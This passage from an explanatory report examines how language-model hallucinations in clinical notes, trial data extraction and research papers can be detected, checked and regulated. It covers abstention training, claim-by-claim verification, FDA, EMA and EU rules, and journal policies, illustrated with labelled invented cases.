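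The same reasoning applies to other data that software can copy. The project's prompts also had the model extract blood-glucose readings and laboratory results, but the paper reports removing the model only from the extraction of vital signs. In a clinical trial, software can transfer laboratory values directly from the hospital's database, and the model can handle the information that exists only in free text. Replacing the model is much harder when the only source is a recorded conversation.

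### Training models to abstain

Developers can also score abstention above a wrong answer during training. *TruthRL* (Wei and colleagues, 2025) gave a model one point for a correct answer, none for "I don't know" and minus one for a wrong answer, so a model that is less than 50% sure scores higher on average by abstaining. Compared with training that rewarded only correct answers, this method reduced hallucinations by 28.9% in tests on four sets of factual questions. This is more direct evidence that rewards affect hallucination than the experiments by Kalai and colleagues, which compared finished models.

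A model that abstains more often will also refuse some questions it would have answered correctly. If a model has a 40% chance of being right on each of 100 questions, abstaining from all of them avoids about 60 wrong answers but loses about 40 correct ones. That makes sense for questions about drug doses, but perhaps not for a researcher who wants ideas and will check them all.

Abstention training can't prevent errors that a model makes confidently. It may also help less with clinical notes than with factual questions, because an AI scribe has to determine what a conversation supports rather than recall facts. Users can also undo the benefit through their instructions. GPT-5-mini almost stopped abstaining when Kalai and colleagues told it that only correct answers would earn credit.

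### Several models on one case

A second model helps most if its mistakes differ from the first one's. If two checkers each miss 20% of errors, together they miss 4% when their misses are unrelated, but still 20% when they miss the same errors.

Combining several answers or models can help only a little. In Fox and colleagues' study of AI judges, pooling eight answers from the same model raised the best design's score on missing facts from 58.5% to 63.4%, where chance is 50%. In their scribe audit, using a second company's model and a tiebreaker added only one percentage point to the share of proposed errors that were upheld.

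In a stroke study, *A Multiagent Large Language Model Framework for Emergency Treatment Recommendation*, Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared six language models working alone with the same models inside a multiagent system. On average, the share of cases with a hallucination fell from 33.6% to 20.6% with the system, and the share with an omission fell from 38.5% to 24.5%.

In the paper's "multiagent" system, one part summarises the case, another leads the model through four diagnostic steps based on guidelines, and a third makes it choose from four options, such as a clot-dissolving drug or a procedure to remove the clot. The parts do not check one another, so the improvement is evidence for breaking a task into steps and limiting the possible answers, but it doesn't show that models correct each other's hallucinations.

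The fixed options raised the accuracy of treatment recommendations by 3.8 percentage points but lowered the accuracy of classifying the stroke's cause by 5.1 points. On average, one case in five still contained a hallucination, and about one in nine did with the best model. Yan and colleagues did not measure how long the system took, which matters because stroke treatment is urgent.

*MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* measured the cost of a multi-step system for summarising patient records. With every model tested, the system included more of the required facts than a single prompt did, but it cost more to run.

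### Checking one trial result

Suppose a model reads the invented migraine report and enters this result in a table for a systematic review: "At 12 weeks, 50 mg a day reduced migraine days by 3.1 a month compared with placebo in the 240 people who completed the trial."

The procedure below borrows from the method in *Teaching the Atomic Sentence Method for Source-Verified, AI-Assisted Literature Synthesis* (Liu, Chu and colleagues, 2026). Liu and colleagues taught 18 health professionals to break papers into statements of no more than 25 words, label each with its author, year and page, and check it against the original PDF. They did not test whether this reduces hallucination, but it leaves a record that someone else can check.

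1. Split the entry into separate claims.
2. Find the passage for each claim in the full trial report, and copy its words and page number.
3. Compare the number, unit, treatment group and time point, and how certain the wording is.
4. Record whether the passage supports the claim, contradicts it or doesn't address it.
5. Correct a contradicted claim from the source, and leave an unaddressed one blank.

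*AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop* (2026) uses the same three verdicts. It labels a claim "contradicted" if the source raises a finding only as a possibility but the claim presents it as definite. This rule would catch the overstated certainty that Fox and colleagues found in clinicians' notes.

For the migraine result, the completed record would look like this:

| Claim | Passage in the report | Verdict | Corrected entry |
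|---|---|---|---|
| The result is from 12 weeks | "By the end of the 12-week trial" | Supported | 12 weeks |
| The dose was 50 mg a day | "a daily 50 mg tablet" | Supported | 50 mg a day |
| The tablet prevented 3.1 more migraine days a month than placebo | "a difference of 1.2 days" | Contradicted | 1.2 days |
| 240 people completed the trial | None, since 240 is the number assigned to treatment | Not addressed | Blank, and ask the investigators |

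The wrong dose passes this check because the report itself contains the misprint. The reviewer should therefore compare the most important details with a second source, such as the trial's protocol, which gives 5 mg. The record should keep both figures and note the conflict until the investigators confirm which is right.

The reviewer then has to list the main results and harms in the report and look for each one in the table. This shows that the model left out the patient who fainted and needed hospital treatment.

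The record should also include the model's original entry, the model's version, the date and who checked the entry. If the team saves only the corrected table, nobody can calculate how often the model was wrong or find other entries with the same fault.

The studies that Gartlehner and colleagues extracted data from had about 148 items each. At the pace of Chung's clinicians, who had to search whole patient records, checking every item this way would take six hours per study, far more than the 41 minutes that AI assistance saved. A team could instead check every number that enters the pooled estimate and a random sample of the rest. If 60 sampled entries contain no errors, the error rate among the unchecked ones could still be as high as about 5%.

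## What do regulators and journals require?

None of the main rules for clinical trials, medical software or medical publishing sets a maximum hallucination rate. The binding rules mostly require accurate records and hold a person or company responsible for any errors, whether a human or a program made them. Regulators discuss hallucination more directly in nonbinding drafts, advice and requests for comment.

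### Drug trials

In the United States, federal regulations bind a trial's sponsor, usually the company developing the drug. FDA guidance recommends ways to comply but isn't binding. The main guidance on AI, the FDA's *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025), was still listed as a draft on the FDA's *Artificial Intelligence for Drug Development* page in May 2026 and in the FDA's entry in a government guidance database in July.

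Bilodeau (2026) reports in *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?* that the commissioner and the chief AI officer have since left the agency, which makes the timing of further guidance uncertain. The FDA (2026) now calls AI "super intelligence" under an executive order, so a search for a final version should also include that term.

The draft covers AI that produces information to support decisions about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. The FDA recommends seven steps for judging whether a model's output is credible:

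1. Define the question that the model will help to answer.
2. Define its context of use, meaning what the model will do and what other evidence will count.
3. Assess the risk.
4. Plan how to show that the output is credible.
5. Carry out the plan.
6. Report the results and any departures from the plan.
7. Decide whether the model is good enough for this use.

Risk depends on how much the model influences the decision and how serious a wrong decision would be. In one of the FDA's examples, a drug can cause a life-threatening reaction, and a model's output alone determines which participants can go home after a dose. Both factors are high, so the risk is high. In another, a model checks how full vials of an injectable drug are. A wrong volume could also be serious, but the manufacturer measures a sample from every batch, which reduces the model's influence and makes the risk medium.

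The draft refers to accuracy and uncertainty, not hallucination, but some of its recommendations would help expose invented data. Under the draft, sponsors should test the model on data its developers didn't use and give a confidence interval for every performance estimate. If people will review the output, sponsors should also test how well the people and the model perform together, which would show whether the reviewers were prone to automation bias.

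The FDA's draft guidance excludes tasks such as writing a regulatory submission, as long as they don't affect patient safety or the reliability of a study's results. It would therefore cover an invented side effect, but probably not an invented reference in a submission's background section.

The international standard for running trials, ICH E6(R3), also concerns accuracy in general. EU law requires sponsors and investigators (the doctors responsible for a trial at each site) to follow the principles of good clinical practice, and the revised standard has applied there since July 2025. An annex on trials that use routine care or existing health data takes effect on January 15, 2027, according to the European Medicines Agency (EMA)'s *ICH E6(R3) Guideline for Good Clinical Practice* (2026). In the United States, the standard is guidance, but federal regulations separately require investigators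 to keep accurate case histories.

E6(R3) requires trial data to be traceable to source records. ACRP's *ICH E6R2 to ICH E6R3 Comparison* (2025) lists medical charts, participants' entries, pharmacy and laboratory records, and wearable sensor readings as possible sources. Electronic systems should also keep an audit trail. For example, if someone corrects a laboratory result from 5.0 to 5.1, the system should record who made the change and when, according to Whitehall Training, which sells courses on the standard.

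Tracing a value back to the record works well when a model invented it while copying from that record, because the record doesn't contain it. If an AI scribe invented the value when writing the note in the record, tracing fails unless the clinic kept the recording of the visit.

European regulators have come closer to addressing hallucination. In an advisory 2024 reflection paper, the EMA warned that language models tend to produce plausible but wrong or incomplete text, and asked companies to check all model-generated text in product information before submitting it. The EMA and FDA then set out ten general principles in *Guiding principles of good AI practice in drug development* (2026). Bleifer (2026) notes in *FDA and EMA Provide Guiding Principles for AI in Drug Development* that these aren't formal guidance for industry.

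European regulators aim to finish more specific guidance on AI in clinical development in 2027, according to EMA (2026) notes of a June meeting with industry. They expect to consult on draft answers to questions about AI in drug-safety monitoring in spring 2027.

### Drug manufacturing

The most restrictive text on language models concerns manufacturing and is also a draft. *Annex 22*, from PIC/S, an international network of medicines inspectors, would supplement European manufacturing rules. Under the draft, companies should not use generative AI or language models in critical applications, meaning those that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity. For other applications, qualified staff should always make sure that the output is suitable.

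The draft allows only models that always give the same output for the same input. This makes a model easier to test, but it doesn't prevent hallucination. A language model that always picks the most probable next token would usually repeat a false statement whenever it received the same input.

Two other provisions of the draft address wrong output more directly. A permitted model should perform at least as well as the process it replaces, so the manufacturer has to know how often that process fails. If the model's confidence is very low, the manufacturer should consider having it return "undecided", which is a form of abstention.

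Many companies objected to the exclusion of language models. GMP Publishing's *European GMP Regulations* (2026) reports that they wanted rules based on how critical the task is and what safeguards surround it. The EMA is now reconsidering the exclusion. Its *Good manufacturing practice* describes a workshop in June and July 2026. For the workshop, the agency asked experts how reliably safeguards can prevent, detect or contain hallucinations and fabricated data, and whether some decisions are too critical for any combination of safeguards and human oversight to be enough.

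### Scribes and decision aids

Whether an AI scribe counts as a medical device depends mainly on the purpose its manufacturer gives it, not on how often it hallucinates. The same product's status can also differ between countries.

| | Drafts a note of the visit | Suggests a diagnosis or treatment |
|---|---|---|
| **United States** | Usually not a device | A device, unless it meets the exemption for decision aids |
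| **United Kingdom** | Probably a device if it summarises with generative AI, probably not if it only transcribes | Generally a device |
| **European Union** | Probably not a device if it only documents the visit | Generally a device, usually subject to outside assessment |

The US exemption comes from the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016. It covers software that gives recommendations to health professionals, doesn't analyse images or signals, and lets them review the basis for each recommendation so that they needn't rely on it. The exemption assumes that they will review it. But in the Pakistani trial of automation bias, trained physicians made more mistakes when a model's advice was wrong, even though they were free to ignore it.

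Under guidance that NHS England published in April 2025, AI scribes that count as medical devices must at least register with the UK's medicines and devices regulator in the lowest risk class. Most manufacturers in that class declare their own compliance, so registration doesn't mean that a regulator has measured how often a scribe invents things. NHS safety standards separately require manufacturers and health-care organisations to assess the clinical risks of their software.

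In August 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI. It names confabulation, or hallucination, as a risk, according to RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*. The paper proposes to classify products by how independently they act and how much harm a wrong output could do. Applied Clinical Trials' *FDA Seeks Public Input on Regulatory Framework for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) adds that products for patients may need tighter controls, because patients are less able to recognise errors.

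The FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* changes no rules, and the agency states on the paper's page that it is neither draft nor final guidance. Comments closed on October 19, 2026, and a government spokesperson told MedTech Dive that the responses would inform future guidance. RAPS's *This Week at FDA* reports that in October a senator released a draft bill that would give the FDA new powers over AI.

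EU legislators have postponed the binding duties that the AI Act will impose on "high-risk" systems. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026), the duties will apply from December 2, 2027 to uses that the Act lists by name, such as triage of emergency patients. They will apply from August 2, 2028 to AI in products that other EU laws already regulate, including medical devices that need an outside assessment.

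High-risk systems will need an appropriate level of accuracy, and their providers must enable human overseers to stay aware of automation bias. These duties probably won't apply to an AI scribe that only documents visits if it isn't a medical device. They also won't apply to most uses of AI in developing medicines, according to Simmons &amp; Simmons' *The EMA and FDA publish 10 Key Guiding Principles* (2026).

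### Papers and evidence reviews

Many medical journals follow the recommendations of the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, under which a chatbot can't be an author because it can't take responsibility for the work. Authors should disclose their use of AI when they submit a paper, in the acknowledgements if it helped with the writing and in the methods section if it helped with the analysis. The committee warns that AI output can sound authoritative but be incorrect, and tells authors to check it. The Committee on Publication Ethics, which advises journals on misconduct, holds authors fully responsible for any part of their paper that an AI tool produced.

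In 2025, Cochrane and three other organisations that set standards for evidence reviews issued a joint position statement. It allows reviewers to use AI if they can show that it won't compromise the rigour of the review. They must report any AI that makes or suggests a judgement, such as whether a study is eligible, and they remain responsible for the result. Data extraction involves such judgements, so a team that used a model for it should disclose this and give evidence that the model was accurate enough.

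Disclosure alone does little to stop invented references. An editor who reads that the authors used a chatbot still doesn't know whether they looked up the papers it suggested. An automatic lookup of references at submission would catch many fabrications, whether or not the authors disclosed chatbot use.

Journals can reject, correct or retract a paper with invented references, but they have no standard penalty. The preprint server arXiv is stricter and holds every author responsible for incorrect references that an AI tool generated. In 2026 Thomas Dietterich, who oversees computer science submissions there, announced a one-year ban for authors whose paper contains clear proof that they didn't check a model's output, such as hallucinated references. After the ban, a reputable peer-reviewed venue must accept their papers before arXiv will post them.

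A ban deters carelessness only if the server catches enough offenders. If it caught 2%, a one-year ban would average out to about a week per offender. The *Lancet* audit suggests that journals act on few of the published cases.

Research misconduct law could impose heavier penalties, but it fits invented references poorly. The US definition of fabrication covers data and results, which clearly includes an invented measurement but arguably not an invented reference. The rules for federally funded health research define recklessness as indifference to a known risk. The risk of hallucination is now well known, so a researcher who published a model's output without checking it would find it harder to claim an honest mistake.

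### An invented adverse event

In this invented case, a company testing a migraine tablet uses a language model to search participants' clinic notes for adverse events. In one note, a doctor advises a participant to call an ambulance if she faints. The model enters "fainted on June 3, taken to hospital", although she never fainted.

The investigator at the site should have caught the false event first. E6(R3) requires investigators to ensure that the data they report match the source records, so someone at the site should have compared the entry with the note. A physician should then have judged whether the tablet could have caused the event. If the sponsor's model sends entries straight to the trial database, the sponsor has to build these checks into the process, because the investigator can't verify an entry without seeing it. Monitors who visit the site often check only a sample of the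 data, so they may well miss a single false event.

The sponsor also has to show that the model is suitable for the task. A good overall accuracy figure isn't enough, because adverse events are rare in most notes. Suppose that 200 of 10,000 notes describe a serious event. The model finds 95% of these events and invents one in 1% of the other notes:

| | Notes | Model reports an event |
|---|---|---|
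| Serious event | 200 | 190 |
| No serious event | 9,800 | 98 |

The model is correct on 98.9% of the notes, yet 98 of the 288 events it reports, or 34%, never happened. The FDA's draft includes the relevant measure, positive predictive value, the share of reported events that are real (here 66%). A small test could easily miss the problem, because at this error rate a model has about a 5% chance of reporting no false events in 300 notes without serious events.

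If staff compare every reported event with the note, they should catch most of the 98 invented events. This reduces the model's influence on the result, as in the FDA's vial example. But the check can't find the 10 real events that the model missed, so staff also have to read at least a sample of the notes in which the model found nothing.

An inspector should be able to see the original note, the entry in the trial database, any correction, and who made it and when. E6(R3) calls for these records, and US regulations on electronic records require the audit trail of corrections. The inspector may also ask for evidence that the sponsor tested the model. Under the FDA's draft, this would be a credibility report, which the sponsor submits or keeps available for inspection. No rule described here specifically requires the sponsor to keep the prompt, the model version or the model's unedited output.

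The sponsor is responsible to regulators for the trial's data and safety reports. The FDA's draft notes that sponsors must comply with safety-reporting rules whatever technology they use. If the fainting looked like a serious and unexpected reaction to the tablet, the sponsor would have 15 days to report it to the FDA, or 7 if it was life-threatening. The sponsor would also have to correct the report on discovering the error. The investigator is responsible for the data from the site. If the sponsor has formally transferred some of its duties to a contractor, US regulations make the contractor responsible for those duties as well.

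These regulations generally don't apply to the company that developed the model, though the sponsor may have a claim against it under their contract. The FDA can bar an investigator from testing drugs for repeatedly or deliberately submitting false information, so one hallucination that nobody noticed is unlikely to end anyone's career.

If an AI scribe had written "the patient fainted" in the note, the database entry would match its source. Responsibility would then shift to the clinician who missed the error when signing the note, perhaps without knowing that a trial would use it.

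### Stricter rules or professional responsibility

The main argument for stricter rules is that the people held responsible for hallucinations often have little chance of catching them. A doctor sees only their own notes, and Healthwatch England has collected reports of errors that clinicians missed and patients found. A vendor can test thousands of notes and knows when it has changed the prompt. The usual purchasing process doesn't necessarily make vendors share that knowledge or improve their products. In Ontario, for example, an AI scribe could score zero for accuracy and still be approved. Regulators could require vendors to measure hallucinations and omissions by a fixed method, publish the results for each version, and repeat the test after every major change.

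People who prefer to rely on professional responsibility reply that doctors, investigators and authors already have to check their work, and that detailed rules go out of date quickly. Within about a year, for example, the EMA was reconsidering the draft exclusion of language models from critical manufacturing. A numerical limit would also be easy to manipulate. In Fox and colleagues' audit, about 28% or 97% of notes had a failure, depending on the reviewer's instructions. And a strict limit could keep out a tool that makes fewer errors than the people it would assist.

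That last objection is a strong argument against a fixed limit, but not against a comparison with current practice, which the manufacturing draft already requires for the models it permits. The disagreement is mostly about whether checking is practical. An author can look up 40 references in an hour or two, so it is reasonable to hold the author responsible for an invented one. A GP with 26 patients a day can't replay 26 consultations. Making that GP responsible for every sentence determines who is blamed for errors but doesn't make the notes much more accurate.
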